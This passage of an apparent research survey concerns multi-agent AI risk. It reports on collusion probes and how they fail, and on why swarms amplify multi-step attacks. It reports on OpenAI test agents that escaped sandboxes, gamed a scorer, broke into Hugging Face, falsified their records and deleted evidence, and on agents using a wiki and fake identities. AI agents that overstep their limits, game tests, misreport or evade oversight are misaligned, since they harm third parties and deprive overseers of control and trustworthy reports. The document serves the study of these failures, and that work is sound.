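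The other remedy let agents check claims against a record that nobody could alter. In a separate experiment on misinformation, this reduced the number of false claims agents believed from 8 in 40 to none. Nakamura and colleagues also recommend stricter controls on powerful agents, such as the one that hands out the hospital's supplies, but did not test them.

These methods suit a company that runs its own team of agents, because the auditor needs to know the team's goal and which agents belong to the suspected coalition. Nobody on the box market knows either of these things. The calculations also don't yet extend to long tasks, in which an early choice may cause damage weeks later.

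Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, note that agents can hide information in ordinary-looking text, so monitoring a channel can never prove that it carries no hidden messages. But a harmful coalition must eventually act, and its bids, orders and votes leave evidence that can be used without understanding its messages.

### Detecting collusion inside the models

Collusion may already have done harm by the time it can be detected from outcomes. Some researchers have therefore looked for earlier signs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise some property from these numbers. Earlier work used probes to detect when a single model was lying.

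Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, applied them to groups. Four agents formed a committee that had to choose between two options. In half of the runs, two members had instructions to steer the vote towards the worse option, and a private channel in which to plan. The researchers recorded each agent's activations at the end of its public messages and found the direction, d, that best separated colluders from honest agents. Agent j then gets the score

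sⱼ = zⱼ · d,

which measures how far its activations, zⱼ, point in that direction.

The next step is to combine the agents' scores. Suppose four agents score 3.1, 2.7, 0.2 and −0.4. The simplest rule takes the highest score, 3.1. Another subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, which gives 2.9 − (−0.1) = 3.0. If a sensitive topic raised every agent's score, to 3.1, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.8, the highest score would still be 3.1, but the difference would fall to 0.2. The second rule is therefore less affected by a shift across the whole group, although it assumes that exactly two agents are colluding. The other three methods compare the agents' full activations or train a further classifier on the group. None of the five methods was best everywhere, and statistical theory gives no reason to expect a single best method when the size of the coalition and the strength of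 the signal are unknown.

The results looked excellent by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On committees like those used in training, all four models tested reached 1.00. The best method for each model also reached at least 0.99 on a card game in which two players passed covert signals. Claude Sonnet, given transcripts of that game and some examples, caught only 11 of 20 colluding groups.

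A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. When Rose and colleagues tested detection on new kinds of tasks, such as reviewing code or framing news stories, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of colluding groups at a 1% false-alarm rate on honest groups. If one group in a thousand colludes, that means about ten false alarms and 0.38 correct detections per thousand groups, so an operator would have to investigate roughly 26 honest groups for each colluding group detected.

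The probes did even worse when agents colluded without being told to. Rose and colleagues reran Shi, Zhang and Yang's mutual-checking game, in which agents drift into approving each other's unverified work. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached 0.73. This may be because these agents were not deceiving anyone, so a probe trained on deceptive agents had little to detect.

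It is less clear whether reading the text would have helped. Rose and colleagues found that agents stated collusive reasoning in only 2 of 229 colluding rounds. Mohsin and Rahman's probe also did no better than guessing on episodes from this game, but their simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89, which they attribute to agents colluding openly in the channel. The results may differ partly because the two teams used different runs and because Rose and colleagues searched the agents' stated reasons and reflections.

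Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, took another approach that needs no examples of bad behaviour to define what is normal. They average the activations of agents in normal runs to get a reference, μ, and measure how far an agent's activations, h, have turned away from it:

δ = 1 − cos(h, μ).

The system flags an agent when δ exceeds 0.12, a threshold chosen using examples kept for tuning. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if a detector misses cases or raises false alarms, it scored 0.94 when agents worked in fixed rounds and 0.93 when they worked at their own pace. The system can also push a flagged agent's activations back towards normal, so the agent can keep working. In these tests, though, an attacker had planted false information or instructions in the agents' prompts, tools or memories, and none of the agents had decided to collude.

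### Three pitfalls in testing the probes

In both studies, the agents that the detectors were supposed to catch had received planted text that the normal agents had not. A detector could therefore score well just by detecting that text, regardless of what the agent did next. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews that included agents that were told to collude but refused.

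The probe from Rose and colleagues couldn't separate colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A reconstruction of the detector from Xu and colleagues flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. It also flagged 76% of agents that had a private channel and an honest reason to coordinate, compared with 19% of ordinary agents. This matters less for the detector's original purpose of finding hijacked agents, where the aim is to detect planted instructions. But an operator who often gives agents legitimate private instructions could expect many false alarms.

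Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe by including refusers among the innocent examples. It caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. However, the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying that they had decided not to go along, and the probe could have relied on that. When the researchers rescored the same public messages without the instructions and private messages, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. With two other models and in code review, it fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80. Some of the drop may have occurred because removing text gives the probe unfamiliar inputs. But the probe also flagged 59% of the groups that had the instruction and never acted on it, so it was responding to more than behaviour.

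Testing detectors after a vote can also overstate how well they work. Rose and colleagues scored their committees after the vote, when the result was already part of the record. At that point, a rule that just checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.99, but it detects nothing beforehand. For language models that read the public discussion, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to judge before the vote.

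The last pitfall is comparing probes with monitors that read text when the public text contains little evidence of collusion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the coalition's option before the vote. Even a classifier that knew every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A probe can easily beat a text monitor under these conditions because the activations carry traces of the secret instruction.

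### What survives

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether a decision to collude can be detected in an agent's activations. They gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to collude; 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices can't succeed by detecting the instructions, because every agent received the same ones.

They also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that no prompt had to mention it. For comparison, they trained other agents the same way on honest replies. The table shows the results for the two probes.

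| Test | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers, full prompt (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% (best version) |
| Trained-in goal against honest training (AUROC) | 0.995 | 0.93 |
| Groups with a trained-in goal that it flagged | 100% | 14% |
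| Honestly trained groups that it flagged | 21% | 0% |

The activations therefore contain some information about the decision, but not enough to detect collusion reliably. Adding more examples of agents that chose to collude did not improve the probe.

The result for agents with a trained-in goal is the most encouraging, because the probes had never seen agents of this kind. The probes could identify these agents even from messages written before any coalition member had publicly argued for the coalition's option. But the last two rows show that a threshold set on one kind of agent doesn't carry over to another. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probes may have detected the style of the training replies instead of the goal.

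Collusion can also be harder to detect when agents know they are being monitored. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal states, the probe trained with refusers caught 71% of collusion attempts, down from 87%. It caught 55% when the colluders were also told to evade the monitor. Resetting the probe's threshold recovered much of the loss. However, these agents were only following a prompt, and the study did not test agents trained to evade a probe.

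## Why many agents can attack better than one

In the box market, three purchasing agents shut out a box maker by placing and cancelling three hundred orders in a week. A single agent could have sent all of those orders, so volume alone doesn't explain why a swarm would be more dangerous. Some of a swarm's advantages come from having many agents, even if they are identical copies of one model. Others depend on the agents knowing or trying different things, so copies help much less than their number suggests.

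### Volume and false identities

Suppose the box maker's ordering system can handle 100 requests a second, and real customers send 20. An agent that checks on its order 30 times a second brings the total to 50, which nobody notices. Three such agents bring it to 110, and the system starts dropping requests. With ten agents the total is 320, so fewer than a third of requests get through, including those from real customers. Blocking one of the ten hardly helps, because the total is still 290.

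Agents can do this without meaning any harm. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Claude agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. The problem was worse because the agents were similar and all chose the same tactic.

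The obvious defence is to limit how much each account can do, which gives an attacker a reason to open more accounts. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave its name to the forging of multiple identities by one participant. Systems without a central authority often use redundancy as protection, querying several participants and accepting the majority answer. If 40 honest buyers rate a box maker as reliable, a rival with 41 accounts can outvote them.

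Douceur proved several limits on what such a system can do about this. Two strangers can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. The puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. If the tests don't all happen at once, the attacker can take them one after another and create as many identities as it likes. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either, because if a newcomer needs q vouchers, an attacker that already has q identities can admit any number of others.

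If each faulty participant presents g identities, a system that can tolerate a fraction φ of faulty identities can tolerate only a fraction of about φ/g of faulty participants. When φ is one third and g is ten, about 3 per cent of participants are enough to defeat it. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

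AI agents probably make such attacks easier. Holding a conversation or completing a small order used to take a person's time, which limited how many convincing accounts one attacker could run. Agents remove much of that limit, and they can all be copies of one model, since fifty votes from copies count as much as any other fifty votes.

### Pooling what each agent knows

A swarm can also work out things that no member knows on its own. Suppose one sales agent sees a food company's agent accept a price of 41 cents, and another sees it refuse 44. Neither observation alone gives a range for the company's maximum price, but by sharing them, the sales agents learn that it is at least 41 cents and below 44.

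To pool what they know, agents must recognise which of their facts matter and believe one another, and many models are bad at this. Anthropic tested groups of four Claude agents on choices between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all the agents shared pointed to the wrong option, but the facts that individual agents held alone were enough to show that the other was right. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. Those groups did worse than chance because their agents kept agreeing on the option that the shared facts favoured.

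### The gain from sharing solutions

Sharing helps most when an attack has several steps and any agent can build on what another has solved. Suppose that an attack has three steps, that each of 50 agents gets one try at each step it reaches, and that each try succeeds with probability 0.1. An agent working alone must succeed three times in a row, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001. The chance that at least one of the 50 completes the attack is

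1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 5%.

Now suppose that any agent that solves a step posts the solution for the others. The group needs only one success at each step. All 50 agents fail at a given step with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the chance of completing the attack is

(1 − 0.9⁵⁰)³ ≈ 98%.

The number of steps makes a large difference:

| Steps in the attack | 50 agents working alone | 50 agents sharing solutions |
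|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 39% | 99% |
| 3 | 5% | 98% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 98% |

Sharing between agents does not help with a one-step task, because the first agent to succeed completes it. As the number of steps in an attack grows, the chance of success soon falls almost to zero for agents working alone but drops only slightly for a group that shares.

Some of this gain comes from the sharing group making more tries. It makes 150, while 50 lone agents make about 56 in total on average, because a lone agent that fails at the first step drops out. But even if an attacker used about 135 lone agents, enough to make about 150 tries on average, their chance of success would be only 13%.

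The calculation also assumes that a solution found by one agent works for the others, and that the agents can tell a real solution from a false one. An agent that wrongly reports success could mislead the other 49.

### Why copies of one model gain less

Multiplying 0.9 by itself fifty times treats the 50 tries as independent, but copies of one model tend to fail at the same steps. Suppose each copy succeeds with probability 0.2 at half of all possible steps, and no copy can do the other half. The average success rate is still 0.1, but an attack with three unrelated steps is now feasible only one time in eight, so its chance of success can't exceed 12.5% however many copies the attacker runs. Without sharing, 50 copies have a chance of about 4%, so sharing roughly triples their chance instead of multiplying it by twenty, as it would if the tries were independent.

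Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent agents a group is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between two agents' results, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. In the example above ρ is 1/9, so 50 copies are equivalent to about eight independent agents, and adding more copies can never raise that number above nine. The formula describes how much a larger sample improves an average, so it is only a rough guide to the chance that at least one agent succeeds.

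Talking to one another can make agents even more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave difficult arithmetic problems to groups of 30 copies of a small Qwen model. When each copy revised its answer alone, the group's answers were about as varied as those of six independent agents, but when the copies read one another's answers first, they were only as varied as those of 1.8. This suggests that sharing can reduce the variety a search depends on, though these were small models answering questions, and an attacker needs one good idea more than a varied set of answers.

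Larger models also behave alike. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together and started them all at once, 18 created a code branch with the same name. In another test, agents were free to make anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

An attacker could use several different models. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that two diverse agents could match or beat 16 identical ones on seven benchmarks. But different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to share wrong answers if they come from the same developer or are more accurate. If that pattern continues, mixing models will help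 less as the models improve.

### Parallel search and division of labour

An attacker with 100 agents could run them separately, put them all in one team, or form several small teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements on 12 long tasks, giving each arrangement the same number of agents and 12 hours. An automatic scorer checked every attempt, and only the best result counted. One task was to develop an attack on a web browser, scored from 0 to 16.

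On the browser task, single agents scored 3.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.75. Teams of ten, whose members shared a forum, averaged 5.40 with a standard deviation of 0.92. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts will on average score

μ + σa_N,

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 2.51 for 100 attempts and 1.54 for ten. The expected best scores are therefore:

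- 100 separate agents: 3.75 + 2.51 × 0.75 ≈ 5.6
- ten teams of ten: 5.40 + 1.54 × 0.92 ≈ 6.8

The formula predicts a 21% gain for the teams, and the measured gain was 17%. Ten teams get fewer chances at a lucky result than 100 separate agents, but a team's average result is much higher.

Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one. A single large team gets only one attempt, and its score fell on all four tasks as it grew from 64 to 100 agents. For a defender, the largest swarm may therefore not be the most dangerous one, and shutting down one team may leave nine others working.

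Teams did worse when a manager assigned the work, so the lack of a central controller did not hold them back. Fixed roles can still be useful. *When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of specialised agents on 25 puzzles from a hacking competition, using four language models. The team solved more puzzles than a single agent with the same budget and tools, and its advantage was largest on puzzles that required several steps. Qi and colleagues expect a larger benefit in real intrusions, which are longer. However, the puzzles had no defenders, who might notice a busy team sooner than a lone agent.

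A fair comparison gives a swarm and a single agent the same amount of computing, because a single agent also does better with more. The UK AI Security Institute tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated attacks of 7 and 32 steps. Performance improved by up to 59% when the models could use 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million. A swarm that uses ten times as many tokens as a single agent might win for that reason alone. Even with equal computing, teams don't always win, and *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the evidence for their advantage as mixed and dependent on the task.

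### A swarm that looked for software flaws

The most direct comparison for cyberattacks comes from Anthropic, which set 45 agents to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and all of them could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. Anthropic compared this swarm with independent agents, each of which had orders to search a particular part of the code. These are the results for the model Claude Mythos Preview:

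| | Coordinated swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens per vulnerability | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |
| Tokens per vulnerability in core code | about 200,000 | about 310,000 |

The swarm found nearly thirteen times as many vulnerabilities as the independent agents, but it used four times as many tokens and could search anywhere. About half of its finds were outside the core code, where the independent agents were not supposed to look. Leaving those out, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient. The swarm still found somewhat more vulnerabilities per token, but the independent agents found only 21, so the difference could be due to chance.

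Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because they had only 12 vulnerabilities in common. But the independent agents found just 21 in total, so they added only nine to the swarm's 266. The experiment also can't separate the effect of communication from the effect of letting agents choose where to search. Independent agents with the same freedom might have done much better. The choice of model mattered too, since a swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 vulnerabilities.

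Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, replies that coordination is likely to help more in real attacks. An agent can often find a flaw in one piece of code without help, but an intruder may have to combine flaws from several places, and agents can use one another's discoveries to work out what to look for. Working in parallel also lets them do more before defenders respond. Anderson gives no measurements, but the sharing calculation supports the argument, because sharing adds nothing to a one-step task. Finding a flaw is close to such a task, whereas an intrusion has many steps. OpenAI's agents used one another's discoveries in their attack on Hugging Face.

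Anthropic also expects coordinated agents to eventually outperform uncoordinated ones, because the agents in its swarm built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

People directed the first widely reported attack of this kind. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, banned the accounts and attributed the group to the Chinese state with high confidence.

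The operators split the work among many Claude agents. According to Anthropic, the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including surveying networks, finding and exploiting weaknesses, and sorting stolen data by value. The operators chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six such decisions per target. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

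Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, which is a drawback when each step of an attack depends on the one before.

The campaign is better evidence for parallel work and division of labour than for sharing. The agents kept a separate record for each target, and Anthropic does not report that what they learned at one organisation helped them at another. Anthropic also did not compare the campaign with one run by a single agent or by ordinary hacking software.

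Many security experts doubted parts of the account. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether they were victims too. One researcher quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that little in the report could be verified. A day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had claimed that the agents made thousands of requests per second. They had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

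The most disputed figure was the share of the work done by AI, put at 80% to 90%. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the computer scientist Katerina Mitrokotsa called the campaign a hybrid and argued that existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks were trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely directed them. The figure is also hard to interpret, because a person who makes five decisions may do little of the work and still determine the result.

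Later cases make the general picture more credible, though most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. After one criminal group broke into a software provider, it took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic named the malware used in another case, a Russian espionage operation, and Microsoft had separately described one of the attack methods. In these operations, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

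## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which no person had chosen as a target. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI called this the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. Wijk and colleagues published an independent investigation on the same day as the report. Two of the three work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

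About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to work persistently and collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. All of them were supposed to be taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a known vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to cut it off from the internet and other agents.

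### From the first note to the outage

The sandboxes shared one service, a package store that let agents download software without going online. On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. They could do this without hacking because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to the store.

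By May 26, agents had used information from this improvised message board to reach the internet through a flaw in the store. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and some cases of forbidden internet access, but agents kept exchanging messages through June.

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the store and it went down. Responders then found that somebody had created an unauthorised account and installed software. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and switched to a fresh copy on July 6, which erased the message board.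 Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

These repairs closed the route by which agents had become administrators, but agents could still leave messages. According to OpenAI, the incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered.

### How isolated agents became a group

When the tests resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability, which was an accident of how they built the test. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

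Stuck agents looked for other ways to pass, and the package store was one of the few things they could reach. The store did not separate its users, so agents could see what others were downloading. On July 8, an agent that took the name PHASEONE10841 from its task found it could create folders in the store. Seven hours later, it concluded that its task was impossible and created a folder with a request for ideas as its name.

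Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. If the "tens of thousands" of agents numbered at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them ever used the board.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Their main project on the board became finding a way to deceive the scorer.

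About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. The investigators call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. The first agent gave it a file of findings to continue from. PHASEONE[big] then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to PHASEONE[big].

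Nobody had put this agent in charge, and the others developed rules for working together as they went. An agent could declare itself the owner of a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. When one team's shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond, a teammate with a spare copy hesitated to upload it without permission. It looked up how long the team had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and uploaded the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes of a riskier plan, received none and went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

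Some of the board's experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out. On July 9, one agent urged another to try something that might permanently crash its sandbox. The volunteer announced the test and was not heard from again, and within ten minutes the others were warning against repeating it. PHASEONE[big] later appointed recruiters to find volunteers for such experiments among agents that had little budget left. Other agents left behind small programs to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, when the information could help only the agents still running.

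Many volunteers had little to lose because they had already seen their flag and believed that this disqualified them. Recruiters reminded them of this. But one agent that still had a very large budget also agreed to end its run early after others pressed it. The agent that first proposed the reporting programs deleted its own program minutes before finishing, because the risk to its task seemed too high.

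Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, though they say this is hard to establish without more experiments. In the period they studied, the group never found a general way to deceive the scorer.

### The intrusion and its discovery

The agents were looking on Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On July 10, an agent called 38148c found 14 Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose private information, including some of the company's own credentials. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it. At about 16:00 UTC, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on one of the servers and became one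 of the attack's coordinators.

The agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines less than 13 hours after they first ran code there. By July 13 they had downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's databases and internal messaging system.

Participation rose quickly once the first method worked. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% on July 11, although some may have joined only briefly. Overall, about 700 of the board's 1,200 agents took part, a lower share because many were active at other times.

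The attack fits the earlier calculation about multi-step attacks, in which any agent can build on what another has solved. 38148c found the logins and the first way in, and others extended its work. But OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to a single agent running on the internal research model, so it is unclear how far one persistent agent could have got without the board.

The main phase of the attack ended at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. Neither company deliberately stopped them. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some external process killed them, but don't know what it was. The remaining agents continued on a smaller scale until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

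Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Meanwhile, agents were still attacking OpenAI's systems. On July 19, agents running on another unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used it to regain administrator access. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the test. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the agents to the break-in. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

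### What the agents said about joining, refusing and warning humans

These models write out their reasoning before they act. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning and checked a sample for signs that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. Agents often wrote that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and the investigators found none that concluded it was allowed. One agent acknowledged the limit but decided to ignore it, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

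The investigators also had an AI model identify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that the group could share | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
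| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or returning a favour | 21 |

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. In the analysis by Wijk and colleagues, only about 30% of the agents were mainly looking for solutions or records of other runs, while about 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The two motives overlap, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

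Refusals were rare. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, but kept using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. An agent named 38148C, apparently the same one that had found the first way into Hugging Face, vetoed the email as social engineering, and the third agent obeyed.

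No agent warned a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases in all the transcripts in which an agent considered doing so. One agent wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify. Some instead raised their concerns with other agents on the message board.

Investigators disagree somewhat about whether the agents tried to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to get past automated checks, but only rare and weak signs of reasoning about human observers. In September 2026, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* added evidence from over 80,000 pieces of code that agents had left on public websites. It concluded that agents had tried to delete evidence of their work and had ignored clear warnings from Hugging Face that the data was sensitive. Deleting files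 does not show whom an agent wanted to deceive, and Swarm traces did not have the agents' private reasoning.

### Limits of the evidence

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. The scope excluded how the behaviour had developed in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI could remove any information that was not public, but the investigators state that they disclosed every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their editing and redaction decisions.

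The transcripts in the final dataset were fairly complete. When the investigators took 100 random messages from the board, they traced 99 to an agent in the dataset. Their second draft had relied on about 285 transcripts, which held only about 30% of the relevant activity. After OpenAI supplied the larger set for the third visit, they first discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts contain falsifications. The ones they found were all small, obvious tests, but they could have missed a skilful one.

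The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. Counts of messages are therefore more reliable than findings about motives, which depend on Sol's reading of the agents' reasoning.

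The attack is also weak evidence of how the same models would behave in ordinary products, because OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. In preliminary tests afterwards, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use. No outside group has confirmed that figure.

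### Two similar incidents

Other OpenAI agents had already formed a group on the public internet. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 15,000 of these were edits to a largely dormant German-language programming wiki.

The agents were answering timed questions that required looking things up online. They were only supposed to read websites, but they found a way to write to them, and first did so on the wiki on May 24. From mid-June, agents that had already seen a question posted the answer for others that would get the same question later. They also shared ways around the sandbox's restrictions. On June 20, one agent posted a technique, and 14 minutes later another reported that it worked.

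Von Arx and colleagues think this was a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They could see only what the agents had posted, and inferred OpenAI's role from the agents' names and internet addresses. According to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), OpenAI said it had not had a chance to review the findings before publication. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that, within a week, volunteers had found more sites that agents had used in this way.

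A third incident occurred during cybersecurity tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran on several models between July 25 and 28. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute knew of no harm to anyone.

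The institute had deliberately given the Mythos 5 agents internet access, Scientific American reported, so they did not break out of their sandboxes. The magazine also reported that agents had contacted real people with malicious files and planted hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding systems. It is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes.

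Mythos 5 agents coordinated much less than the agents in the Hugging Face attack, but Anderson notes that they communicated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. As in OpenAI's package store, whatever one agent left behind was available to the next, even if the two never ran at the same time.

### Why it happened

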